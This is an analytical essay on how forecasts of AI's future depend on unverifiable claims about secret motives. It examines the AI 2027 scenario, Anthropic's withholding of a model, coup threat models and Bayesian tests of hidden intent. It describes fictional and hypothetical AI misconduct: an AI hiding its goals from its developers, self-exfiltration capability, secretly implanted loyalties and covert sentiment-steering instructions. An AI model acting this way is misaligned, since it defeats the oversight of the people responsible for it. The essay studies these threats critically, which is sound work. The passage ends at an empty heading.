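# Secret Motives as Premises in Accounts of AI Development

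## What is a hidden-intent premise?

A hidden-intent premise is a claim, used as a step in an argument or story, that an actor has an aim it conceals. Such premises are common in writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies and governments make the large decisions and outsiders see little of how they make them. Some critics hold that AI companies' public warnings of danger have a secret motive, which is to win favourable rules. The activity itself can also be secret. Other writers hold that a rival government is covertly racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and that its public statements about other priorities are cover.

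Companies lobby for rules that suit them, and governments run secret programmes, so a claim about hidden intent can be true. Such claims need separate handling because a forecast may depend entirely on one that its readers cannot check.

### Four descriptions of one decision

Much of the confusion comes from using the words capability, intent, motive and incentive interchangeably. Capability is what an actor can do, whether or not it wants to. Intent is what the actor has decided or plans to bring about, and motive is its reason for that aim or act. An incentive is a feature of the actor's situation that rewards an act, whatever the actor privately wants.

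Anthropic's decision about who could use Claude Mythos Preview shows the difference. In April 2026, the American AI company announced that the model was its most capable so far and that it would not offer the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and a small number of partner organisations would get access for defensive cybersecurity work.

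Anthropic had for its own use a model that outsiders could not buy, and the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company announced that it had decided to withhold this model from general release while it developed safeguards for later ones. The announcement is direct evidence of the company's intent, and anyone can compare it with what the company did next. Anthropic added that its own safety policy did not require the decision, so the company had a choice, and it makes sense to ask why it chose to withhold the model.

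The company's stated reason was that skills useful to defenders would also help attackers if everyone had them. A sceptic could propose other motives, such as the prestige of owning a model too dangerous to sell, or the wish to use it first. A hidden-intent premise usually enters an account when someone replaces the stated reason with a secret one.

The incentives are easier to establish. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that a company that keeps its best systems internal can automate the work of its AI researchers, who are its scarcest staff, and speed up its own development out of sight of regulators and competitors. Every leading company stands to gain in these ways, even if its managers never think about it. Companies also have an incentive to sell their models widely, since a model that few customers can buy earns little. An analyst can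 therefore use a list of incentives to decide which motives to consider, but not to determine which one a company acted on.

Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The release is strong evidence against any claim that the company intended to keep that class of model to itself permanently. It provides little evidence of why the company waited, because a company afraid of misuse and a company that wanted a head start could both have followed that timetable.

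Criminal law makes a similar distinction between intent and motive. *Why Motive Matters* (Williams, Votruba and Eagle, 2025) gives the example of a stolen wallet. A prosecutor in the United States must show that the defendant took the wallet and meant to deprive the owner of it permanently. Whether the thief wanted the money for illicit drugs or for lifesaving medicine is largely irrelevant to guilt, though it can affect the sentence. Some legal theorists doubt that the distinction is so clear. *The Unity of Motive* (Guver, 2024) describes a view on which a motive is simply a further intention. The jurist Salmond called this the "ulterior intent", meaning the part of the agent's plan that lies beyond the criminal act. In Anthropic's decision, withholding the model would be the immediate intent and hindering attackers the ulterior one. The distinction is still useful because an outsider can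 often establish what was decided but not why.

It also guards against a known bias. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke in which participants judged a car accident caused by speeding. More of them named the driver as the primary cause when the driver was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when the driver was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift, although the reason for speeding had no bearing on what caused the crash. A reader who has accepted that a company has a bad motive may misjudge what the company did in the same way.

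### Whose intent, what is secret, and what depends on it

A hidden-intent premise may describe the intent of a person (a chief executive who wants control of the industry), a faction (a group of officials inside a ministry), a company or a government. It becomes less clear what would make the claim true as the actor gets larger.

Hidden-intent premises also differ in what the actor conceals. It may be an aim, such as winning favourable rules, a project, such as an unannounced laboratory or model, or a belief about the technology, as when an executive promises AGI within a few years but privately doubts it. A project needs staff, chips, electricity and money, all of which leave traces. A private aim or belief may leave no evidence except what people wrote or said to one another.

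*This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge at the start of 2025, is an example of a story about a hidden project. It hypothesized that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already built its next major model and kept it for internal use because the return was greater than from selling access to millions of users. The case rested partly on the absence of another model, Claude Opus 3.5, which observers had expected from Anthropic in October 2024. Within weeks, people had explained that absence in several ways. Some thought the training run had failed, and some thought Anthropic had removed the name from its website to keep investors' trust before a funding round. Anthropic's chief executive said the company still planned to release the model, and Bloomberg reported that it had improved less than its size and cost warranted. The post called its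 own theory "pure speculation" that felt compelling "because it makes sense", but that is weak support when several incompatible explanations also fit the missing model.

The most important distinction for judging an account is whether its hidden-intent premise is essential or incidental. A premise is essential if the conclusion no longer follows once it is deleted, and incidental otherwise. For example, one argument holds that a rival government is secretly racing to AGI, so one's own country must race too. Without the secret race, the conclusion has no support. Another argument holds that AI companies keep their best models in-house because they crave power, so the public sees less than the best AI in existence. That conclusion still follows without the craving for power, because it depends only on the companies keeping the models in-house.

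Some arguments depend on the hidden aim but not on its being hidden. A government that announced it was racing to build AGI would give its rivals as much reason to respond as one that hid it, perhaps more. An argument does depend on secrecy when its conclusion is about trust, for instance that nobody should rely on that government's assurances in a treaty.

### What an organisation intends when its members disagree

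A phrase such as "the company wants" treats many people as one. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher List distinguishes three things such a phrase could mean. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what members separately think, such as the majority view in a poll. A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe to be shared, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the organisation as an agent. It is whatever state of the organisation guides its actions, and a board or committee typically produces it.

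Premises about the secret aims of companies and governments nearly always need the corporate sense of intent, and evidence about the staff does not settle them. In late 2026, Axios reported a dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep future models for internal use only, with some people wanting training to stop, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees also feared executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. A poll of those employees would have measured an aggregate attitude but would not have shown what either company had decided.

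On a simple theory, a group intends something if all or most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert gives a counterexample to the same theory of group belief, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, in which every member of a philosophy department thinks eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how the others would react. It seems wrong to say that the department holds this view. Conversely, as List observes, a state can act through its intelligence services on attitudes that most citizens have never thought of. This partly answers the objection that a large organisation could never keep an aim secret because too many people would have to know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, the United States pays for physics research to win the space race, and a graduate student funded by it works on rockets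 while caring only about a career and a mortgage. The student contributes to the aim without sharing it, and could do so without knowing of it.

An organisation can decide on something that none of its decision-makers favours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, gives the example of three colleagues choosing whether to take a train. The same can happen with a decision about an AI model. Suppose three directors agree to withhold a model only if misuse would be serious, rivals have nothing similar, and the company can afford the lost sales.

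| | Serious misuse? | Rivals behind? | Affordable? | Withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three questions and follows its own rule, it withholds the model, even though each director would have released it. A journalist who later interviewed all three directors in confidence would find that none of them had wanted this outcome, and might well suspect a secret reason, although the procedure alone produced the result.

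Philosophers disagree about whether such a board has a mind of its own. Critics of Pettit reply that each director intends the board to be consistent, and that this intention explains the outcome without any group mind. The dispute matters little for testing a hidden-intent premise, because on either view the evidence is in the rules and votes. List's point about the burden of proof matters more in practice. People presume that a human being is an agent, but anyone who says a group is an agent has to show it. This can usually be shown for a company with a board, but it may not be possible for "the labs" as a single actor with a single plan. In an example from John Searle, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scattered strangers in a park all run to the same shelter when rain starts, and a dance troupe could make exactly the same movements by design. Similarly, several companies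 that all keep their best models for internal use may be following a common plan, or each may be responding separately to the same conditions.

Motive is even harder to assign to a group. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even though each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. They clearly share the intent to pass it, but there is no single real reason behind the law. There may also be no intention to find. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against reading every visible act of an AI company as a deliberate message, because observers may take an act to mean something the company didn't intend, and the company may have meant nothing by it. A premise about an organisation's intent is much easier to examine once it names the person or body whose decision would make it true.

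### Three senses of "unverifiable"

Critics often call claims about secret intent unverifiable, and the word covers three different problems.

Often "hidden" means that outsiders do not currently have access to the evidence. The minutes, messages and witnesses exist, but the person making the claim cannot reach them. Time, a leak or a court order can change that. In the first days of March 2026, an outsider who said that Anthropic was already using a stronger model than it sold could hardly have proved it. By 7 April, the company had published the date on which internal use began.

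It can also mean that access will come too late. A government that must decide this year whether to fund a crash programme cannot use a rival's archive that opens in thirty years. A leak helps if it comes early enough. A court order does too, but only if the court has power over the actor, which a domestic court seldom has over a foreign state. Without either, the decision-maker can wait or choose a course that works tolerably well whether the premise is true or false.

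The remaining problem is that no possible observation would count against the claim. Suppose someone believes that a company's spending on safety is a front, but would have treated a refusal to spend as an admission. Time, a leak or a court order can't settle the matter, because the believer would count whatever emerged as support. The claim becomes testable only if the believer says in advance which finding would make them give it up. A claim that time could test can also become untestable. The Algorithmic Bridge expected that "we'll find out eventually" about OpenAI's hidden model, and so treated the claim as one that time could test. A defender who answered every later release by saying that the real model was still hidden would have made the claim untestable.

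Researchers cannot directly observe what someone was thinking, even with full access to an archive. They must rely on what people say and do, as List notes, and people sometimes have an incentive to misrepresent their views. A claim about the motives of a person or institution can therefore be "verified" only in the sense that the evidence for it has become very strong. The hidden goals of AI systems are a different question, because researchers can run a model repeatedly, copy it and inspect its internal workings, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

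### Prior probability, likelihood ratio and updating

Probability can be used to describe how strong a hidden-intent premise is. Suppose Maya wonders, a week before her birthday, whether her housemates are secretly planning a party. Before noticing anything unusual, she puts the chance at 10%, because about one in ten birthdays in her circle involves a surprise party. This 10% is her prior probability.

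Then a conversation stops as she enters the kitchen. She guesses that this would happen in 60% of the weeks before a surprise party and in 20% of the weeks when there is none. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 3. Out of 100 such birthdays, 10 would have a party in the making, and 6 of those would bring a hushed conversation. The other 90 would bring 18. So 6 of the 24 hushed conversations come from a party, and Maya should now put the chance at 25%. Changing a probability in this way is called updating. The short form of the sum uses odds, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false:

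new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds were 1 to 9, and they are now 3 to 9.

The next day she finds a receipt for thirty balloons. She would expect to find one in 40% of the weeks before a party and in 1% of other weeks, so the likelihood ratio is 40. The odds of a party rise from 3:9 to 120:9, a probability of about 93%. (She can multiply the ratios only if neither clue changes the probability of the other, both when there is a party and when there isn't.) The receipt is much stronger evidence than the hush, because people fall silent for many reasons but seldom buy thirty balloons. If the housemates had only been cheerful at breakfast, which is equally likely with or without a party, the ratio would have been 1 and her estimate would not have changed. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model is similarly weak evidence about motive, because fear of misuse and the wish for a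 head start both make that decision likely.

The prior matters as much as the clues. Maya's brother, who knows these housemates have never organised anything, starts at one in a thousand. He accepts both of her likelihood ratios, multiplies the same way, and gets about 11%.

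## How do accounts of AI's future come to depend on concealed motives?

Many forecasts about AI are scenarios, or concrete, dated stories of how events could unfold. An analyst can extend a chart of computing power to 2030 without knowing what anyone wants, but a scenario writer has to decide whether the president takes over a company, and readers expect a reason. If the public record contains none, the writer has to invent one. Scenarios about secretive companies and governments therefore tend to include many claims about private aims, even when the writer set out to write about technology.

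### The motives in *AI 2027*

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, using each to speed up research on the next. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the company's researchers find signs that it is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans keep control of AI, though only a tiny group holds that control.

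The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped and restarted the draft many times. They wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed the most plausible, then wrote a more hopeful one from the same branching point. The scenario's website reports about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors and make their decisions, and feedback from more than 100 people. It gives the goal as "predictive accuracy" and says the story is not a recommendation. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

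A tabletop exercise can expose a decision that no sensible player would make, but it can't show what China's leader would do, because the person playing the leader knows no more about the leader's private views than anyone else in the room. Expert feedback has the same limit. CFG, a European think tank, convened independent experts to refine its AI scenarios, but such experts can correct an error about chips far more reliably than an error about someone's secret aims.

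The table lists the main turns in *AI 2027* that depend on a leader, an official or a government wanting or hiding something, and the support the authors offer for them. Their notes on these turns cite no particular exercise.

| Date in the story | What someone wants or hides | Concealed? | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain wants AI that speeds up AI research, to beat Chinese and American rivals | No | Incentive |
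| Mid-2026 | China's leader, long suspicious of software companies, commits fully to AI | Not stated | Incentive: China is falling behind |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain cites danger as its reason for withholding Agent-2, but wants to concentrate on internal research | Yes | Incentive |
| January 2027 | Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years | Yes | Evidence: links to reports on espionage |
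| February 2027 | China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2 | Yes | Incentive, and an account of how the theft could work |
| February 2027 | The president leaves OpenBrain in private hands | No | Incentive: advisers fear ruining a profitable industry |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain keeps British testers uninformed by defining "deployment" narrowly | Yes | A link about real testing agreements, but nothing on motive |
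| August to November 2027 | American leaders prefer a lead over China to a treaty | No | Incentive |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's chief executive "feigns neutrality" while proposing that work continue | Yes | Nothing for the pretence |
| November 2027, hopeful ending | A few of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world | Yes | Old emails, and an account of how a power grab could work |
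| May 2028, hopeful ending | The public version of the AI has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment | Yes | Nothing |

Accounts of AI's future mostly infer concealed motives from incentives. The espionage premise has the best evidence, because intelligence services leave traces when police or companies catch them. But past spying is stronger evidence that China would try to steal secrets than that its leaders would risk their agents on one particular theft.

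The premise about world domination has the weakest support. The emails come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In one of them, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned against a company structure that would let one person become a dictator. This is good evidence that people at OpenAI feared such an outcome, but very little evidence that anyone wanted it. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the people concerned would not describe their wish as world domination "even in the privacy of their own minds". An executive would think about acting before the president seizes the AI, and a president would think about reining in an unelected executive. If so, the premise would be consistent even with a private diary entirely about protecting democracy.

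Little in the story depends on this secret motive. The people in charge of OpenBrain's AI never attempt a coup in the hopeful ending, and the committee's members would have reason to share power and log everyone's use of the AI even if they only suspected one another. The story doesn't need the chief executive's pretence either. An executive who openly favoured continuing could have proposed the same compromise, and the committee would still have had to vote.

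The premises about China are harder to remove. The committee hesitates to stop Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind, and DeepCent is that close because China's leader concentrated the country's computing power and its spies stole Agent-2. Without those decisions, the argument for continuing has to rest on OpenBrain's American rivals, which *AI 2027* places several months behind. The catastrophe also depends on an AI's concealed motives, because Agent-4 hides its goals from OpenBrain. *AI 2027* compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as necessary. It explains at length how training could produce such goals in an AI, but offers no comparable explanation for the human chief executive.

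Because OpenBrain is fictional, *AI 2027* can stipulate its motives. When the company withholds Agent-2, the scenario puts quotation marks around "responsibly" to show readers that safety is not the whole reason. Nine months before the date of that fictional decision, a real company, Anthropic, withheld Claude Mythos Preview and gave a safety reason. Readers who remember OpenBrain may feel that they already know Anthropic's motive, but nothing in the scenario is evidence about it.

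### Critics who expected different behaviour

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is a commentary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and gives only its author's views. The author also expects humans to lose control, most likely in 2028, but thinks people will behave differently along the way. The commentary doubts that China would suddenly "wake up" to AI in mid-2026, because societies seldom do so without a dramatic event. China's leaders would probably be content to stay slightly behind, using spies to copy algorithms but not sacrificing those spies to steal a whole model. The commentary also argues that President Trump is too unpredictable for anyone to assume he will defer to advisers, and that Agent-2 would be an open secret, because employees and executives love to talk about their successes and companies need to release models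 to attract investors and staff.

Most of these claims are also about minds, and the commentary gives little more evidence for them than the scenario gives for its own. The point about secrecy is stronger because anyone can check whether companies gain by publicising their models, though they can also gain by holding one back, as the Mythos case shows. The two accounts conflict over the theft of Agent-2. The MIRI commentary calls the theft doubtful but suggests that China might have begun to nationalise its AI companies by then, which would alarm Washington in much the same way. It concludes that the difference hardly matters to the story. If so, the theft is an incidental premise, although it is one of the most dramatic events in the scenario.

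The post *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* objects mainly to the speed of technical progress, but it also questions how officials behave in the scenario. Its author has never seen the White House identify a problem, assemble ten people and complete a vote within a month, and finds the president surprisingly credulous for consulting an AI on geopolitics. The author also expects more petty selfishness from the people who oversee the most powerful AI on Earth. In the scenario they refrain from seizing power, but the author thinks they would still use the AI for private gain, such as by starting companies in asteroid mining or chip manufacturing.

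The same post argues that it would be strange for the president to merge the leading American AI projects into one, since nationalisation is rare in modern American history and several laboratories might make more breakthroughs than one. It then suggests that fear of the AI might make some officials want to slow the work down, which would explain the merger. In *AI 2027*, the purpose is to protect OpenBrain's lead. Since these opposite motives lead to the same act, an actual merger would not show that the scenario had given the right reason for it.

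Another objection to *AI 2027* is that nothing guarantees OpenBrain's dominance. A commenter on *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* replied that OpenBrain is just the name for whichever company is ahead. That answers the objection about dominance, but it gives no reason to think the leading company will be secretive.

### An earlier scenario and a later one

The idea of a Chinese awakening predates *AI 2027*. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. It was widely read in policy circles, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). *AI 2027* links to the essay's chapter on lab security in the part of the story that introduces the Chinese spies.

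Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, would soon follow. He thought it would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that they were in effect giving them to China. He therefore expected, and wanted, the United States government to take charge of the laboratories' work before the end of the decade.

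The essay's argument depended on China making an all-out effort once its leaders understood what AGI meant, not on China already racing in secret in 2024. Aschenbrenner cited as evidence China's ability to build power stations and factories quickly and its record of industrial espionage. These show what China could do and what its government had already been willing to do, but not what its leaders would decide about a technology whose importance, by the essay's own account, they had not yet grasped. The forecast is also hard to refute, because leaders who have not changed their minds one year could still do so the next. *AI 2027* made a similar forecast easier to check by dating the change to mid-2026 and describing what should follow, including a giant data centre at a named nuclear power station.

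After the descriptive *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that its next big project would be prescriptive, a scenario of how the American government should act while AI is advancing rapidly. It released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In a prescriptive scenario, the motives of the people who receive the advice matter less. If the plan has the president sign a treaty, a critic who replies that this president would never want one has found an obstacle but has not shown that the plan is bad. Foreign governments and rival companies don't take the plan's advice, however, so anyone who writes such a plan still has to assume how they would respond, including whether they would cheat.

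### Asking what someone could do

Writers can discuss abuse of power while making far smaller claims about minds by using a threat model, which is an analysis of what could happen if some actor had a harmful aim. It need not claim that anyone has that aim. For example, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, without asserting that any particular group intends to.

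The report starts from the premise that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan or stay at home. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check if they obeyed one leader. The report identifies three ways this could happen. A head of government or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person alone. Someone with access to the training process could give the systems a secret loyalty, which later systems would inherit if the earlier ones helped to build them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The report proposes safeguards against these routes, including rules against AI assistance with coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems.

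An investigator can examine each step without knowing anyone's motives, by checking who can change the training data, whether a second person would notice, and whether the model obeys an illegal order in a test. Kokotajlo and colleagues do a similar analysis in an appendix on power grabs, which describes how a chief executive could order one generation of AI to make the next one secretly obedient. The appendix would be just as useful if the committee members in the main story didn't fantasize about ruling the world.

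A threat model has to assume that someone might want to seize power, since otherwise there would be no reason for safeguards against it. But this assumption can be weak and general. Suppose that 20 people will at some point be in a position to misuse a powerful AI, and that each independently has a 2% chance of being willing to try. The chance that at least one is willing is then 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The company would therefore have good reason to install a safeguard that applies to all 20, even though a journalist who accused any one of them of being willing would have a 98% chance of being wrong.

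Such a safeguard also accuses nobody, so an honest executive can accept it without admitting to anything. The danger is that people retelling the analysis can easily turn a report that a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty into a rumour that the chief executive plans to. *AI 2027* is more careful about Agent-2. When OpenBrain's safety team finds that the system could survive and copy itself outside the company, *AI 2027* notes that this result shows only what Agent-2 is able to do, not whether it would "want" to.

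### Why detail persuades

The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a lively style, and the AI Futures Project credits him with the fun parts. A columnist in The Star called the result essentially rigorously researched science fiction. Vivid detail makes a story easier to picture and criticise, but it also tends to make the story seem more likely than it is.

A combination of two events can never be more probable than either event alone. People who judge the combination to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their most famous experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda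 was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

In another experiment in the paper, participants read about Mr P., a mild but secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. They ranked several possible findings by probability. For one group of 86 people, these included that Mr P. had killed one of his employees. A second group of 86 instead read that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. This longer statement is less probable because it excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge or money. Yet the second group ranked it higher than the first group ranked the shorter one. Half of the second group thought their version of the killing was more likely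 than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with only 23% of the first group.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high guesses) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual had contradicted themselves. Readers of a scenario are in the same position, because they see the detailed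 story without the bare outcome to compare it with.

Accounts of AI's future probably come to depend on concealed motives because people mistake a story's coherence for its probability. A break in diplomatic relations seems unexplained until the story adds an invasion that causes it, and a secret motive explains a company's decision in the same way. "OpenBrain withholds its best model so that it can pull ahead unseen" can feel more likely than "OpenBrain withholds its best model" because it gives a reason, even though it describes fewer possible futures.

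Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, object that participants may understand "probable" in its everyday sense of "plausible", and that the error shrinks when the question is about numbers of people. Tversky and Kahneman also found that it shrinks. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of participants erred when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. The objection matters for theories of human rationality, but it is less reassuring about readers of scenarios, who seldom think in numbers and usually ask only whether a story is plausible.

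### What five likely premises add up to

The effect is largest in a long chain of events. Suppose the path to the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* needs five decisions. China's leader commits fully to AI, China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself, the president leaves the company in private hands, and the committee votes to continue. Suppose too, purely for illustration, that each is 70% likely given that those before it have happened. Each step sounds like a safe bet, but the chance of all five is:

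0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or about 17%

Each figure has to be estimated "given that those before it have happened" because a president who has just learned of a Chinese theft may behave differently from one who has not. If someone instead judged each decision separately at 70%, the chance of all five could be far lower than 17%, or as high as 70% if the same futures produce all five.

The ending itself may have a probability higher than 17%, because other routes may lead to it. In the MIRI commentary, for example, Chinese nationalisation alarms Washington as much as a theft would. Suppose that whenever one of the five decisions goes the other way, there is an even chance that something else keeps events on course. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85, and the whole chain with a probability of about 44%. A reader needs to discount a scenario's conclusion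 less if more of its motives turn out to be incidental to the outcome.

A scenario with a low probability can still be a good forecast. A story with a probability of 17% can be much more likely than any other story of similar detail. The MIRI commentary makes this point about timing. *AI 2027* follows the most plausible next step each time, so its story runs unrealistically smoothly, without the wars, scandals and tariffs that would delay some of its events. Adding a particular war would make the story feel more realistic but also make it less probable, since that war will probably not happen.

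### Whether a useful story has to be probable

Scenario writers reasonably reply to this arithmetic that a story can be useful without being probable. The AI Futures Project calls its task impossible and compares it to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Writing out a whole future helped the group notice questions and connections it had missed. It also committed the group to concrete predictions, so others can judge years later who was right.

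The reply is sound when someone uses the story to test a plan. According to AI Futures Project, many proposals for governing AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they help. For example, a story about a treaty that limits the training of large models might have one signatory hide a data centre. Even if that story has a probability of only 5%, it shows that the treaty needs inspections. The hidden aim is then a supposition, as it is in a threat model, and nobody has to believe it.

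Only some of a scenario's claims can be checked against later events. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the United States merged its leading AI projects or whether a company kept its best model in-house for months. But checking whether a chief executive only pretended to be neutral would require emails or witnesses to come to light. If a scenario predicts public events well, readers may also trust its account of private motives, which no one has checked.

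The reply fails when someone treats the story as a reason to act as if its premises were true. In *AI 2027*, the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft, and the Pentagon draws up plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. If a real leader wanted to prepare for a scenario with a probability of 17%, better protection for AI models would be worth buying, because it also works against criminals and other states. A pre-emptive strike, however, would have about a five in six chance of being a response to events that were not going to happen. The probability of the premises matters more when an action is more harmful and harder to reverse.

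This reply only partly works for *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* also sets out to predict. When Kokotajlo introduced it, he described the team as "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". That aim is more modest than predictive accuracy but harder to score, because a reader can nearly always find some resemblance. For example, Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview resembles OpenBrain's about Agent-2, but Anthropic released a model of the same class nine weeks later, whereas OpenBrain still has no plans to release Agent-2 after four months.

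## Can a claim about secret intent be tested?

An outsider can test a claim about secret intent without access to anyone's mind, as long as the claim makes some observations more likely than others. The tests are usually weak, because people with something to hide try to look as if they don't. But weak evidence can add up over time, and probability theory limits what anyone can reasonably conclude from silence and denials.

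An analyst might start with a 10% prior probability that a certain government is running a secret project to build AGI, and estimate that, if the project exists, there is a 20% chance each year that somebody will leak convincing proof of it. A year without a leak then has a probability of 0.8 if the project exists and 1 if it doesn't, because there would be nothing to leak. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is the same with any others.

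### What silence and denials are worth

Of 1,000 governments about which the analyst would make the same estimates, 100 would have a secret project, and 80 of those would get through the year without a leak. All 900 governments without a project would also have no leak. So 80 of the 980 governments without a leak would have a project, and the analyst's probability falls from 10% to about 8.2%. The odds fall from 1:9 to 0.8:9, and each further year without a leak multiplies them by 0.8 again. After five years without a leak, they are about 0.33:9, a probability of about 3.5%.

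One quiet year is weak evidence against a project, but a leak would prove that one exists, since in this example only a real project can leak. In practice, people also forge documents and misread real ones. If a convincing but false leak appeared in 1% of years when there was no project, a leak would raise the probability of a project from 10% to about 69%, and a quiet year would still lower it from 10% to about 8.2%.

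The five-year figure assumes that the chance of a leak stays at 20% a year however long the secret has already lasted. But a project that has stayed secret for four years probably has good security. Suppose that half of all such projects are careless and have a 40% chance of leaking each year, while the other half never leak. The first year without a leak is exactly as informative as before, but after five years the probability that the project exists is 5.6% instead of 3.5%, and it can never fall below about 5.3%. An analyst who keeps multiplying by 0.8 will become too confident that there is no project.

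Now suppose a spokesperson denies that the project exists. A government would almost certainly deny it whether or not it had a secret project. If the probability of a denial is 95% in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst's estimate doesn't change. People who distrust a denial often point out that the government "would say that anyway", which is also why the denial isn't evidence that the project exists.

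A response is informative only if one kind of government is more likely to give it. Suppose that 30% of governments without a project would invite foreign inspectors to look wherever they liked, but only 3% of governments with one would take the risk. After one quiet year, an invitation would reduce the probability of a project from 8.2% to about 0.9%. Without an invitation, it would rise to about 11%. The increase is small because most governments without a project would not invite inspectors either, as they have other secrets to protect.

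### Why silence and a leak cannot both support the claim

The analyst could not have treated the quiet year as a sign that the project exists while also being ready to treat a leak as proof of it. This follows from an identity in probability theory:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the claim, E is a possible observation, and P(H | E) is the probability of the claim given E. The claim can be true with E or without it, so P(H) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. The probability of each case is the probability that E occurs (or doesn't) multiplied by the probability of the claim given that outcome.

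The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two probabilities the analyst might hold a year later. In the example, a leak has a probability of 2% (a 10% chance that the project exists times a 20% chance that it leaks if it does) and would raise the probability of the claim to 100%. Silence has a probability of 98% and would lower it to 8.16%. The average is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 8.16% = 10%, which is the prior. Because a weighted average lies between the numbers that go into it, silence must lower the probability if a leak would raise it.

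In 2007 the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule "conservation of expected evidence". It is also known as the law of total expectation, according to the LessWrong reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The rule covers the size of the changes as well as their direction. The analyst has a 98% chance of a fall of about 1.8 percentage points and a 2% chance of a rise of 90 points, so the expected change is zero. Someone who knows that next year's news will strengthen their belief, whatever the news is, should either raise their estimate today or admit that the news is irrelevant.

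Silence sometimes supports a claim. If a country's leading AI researchers all stopped publishing in the same month, that would be evidence of a secret project, because researchers normally publish and a government that recruited them might forbid it. This inference obeys the rule as long as the analyst would have counted continued publication as evidence against a project.

### Earl Warren's "most ominous sign"

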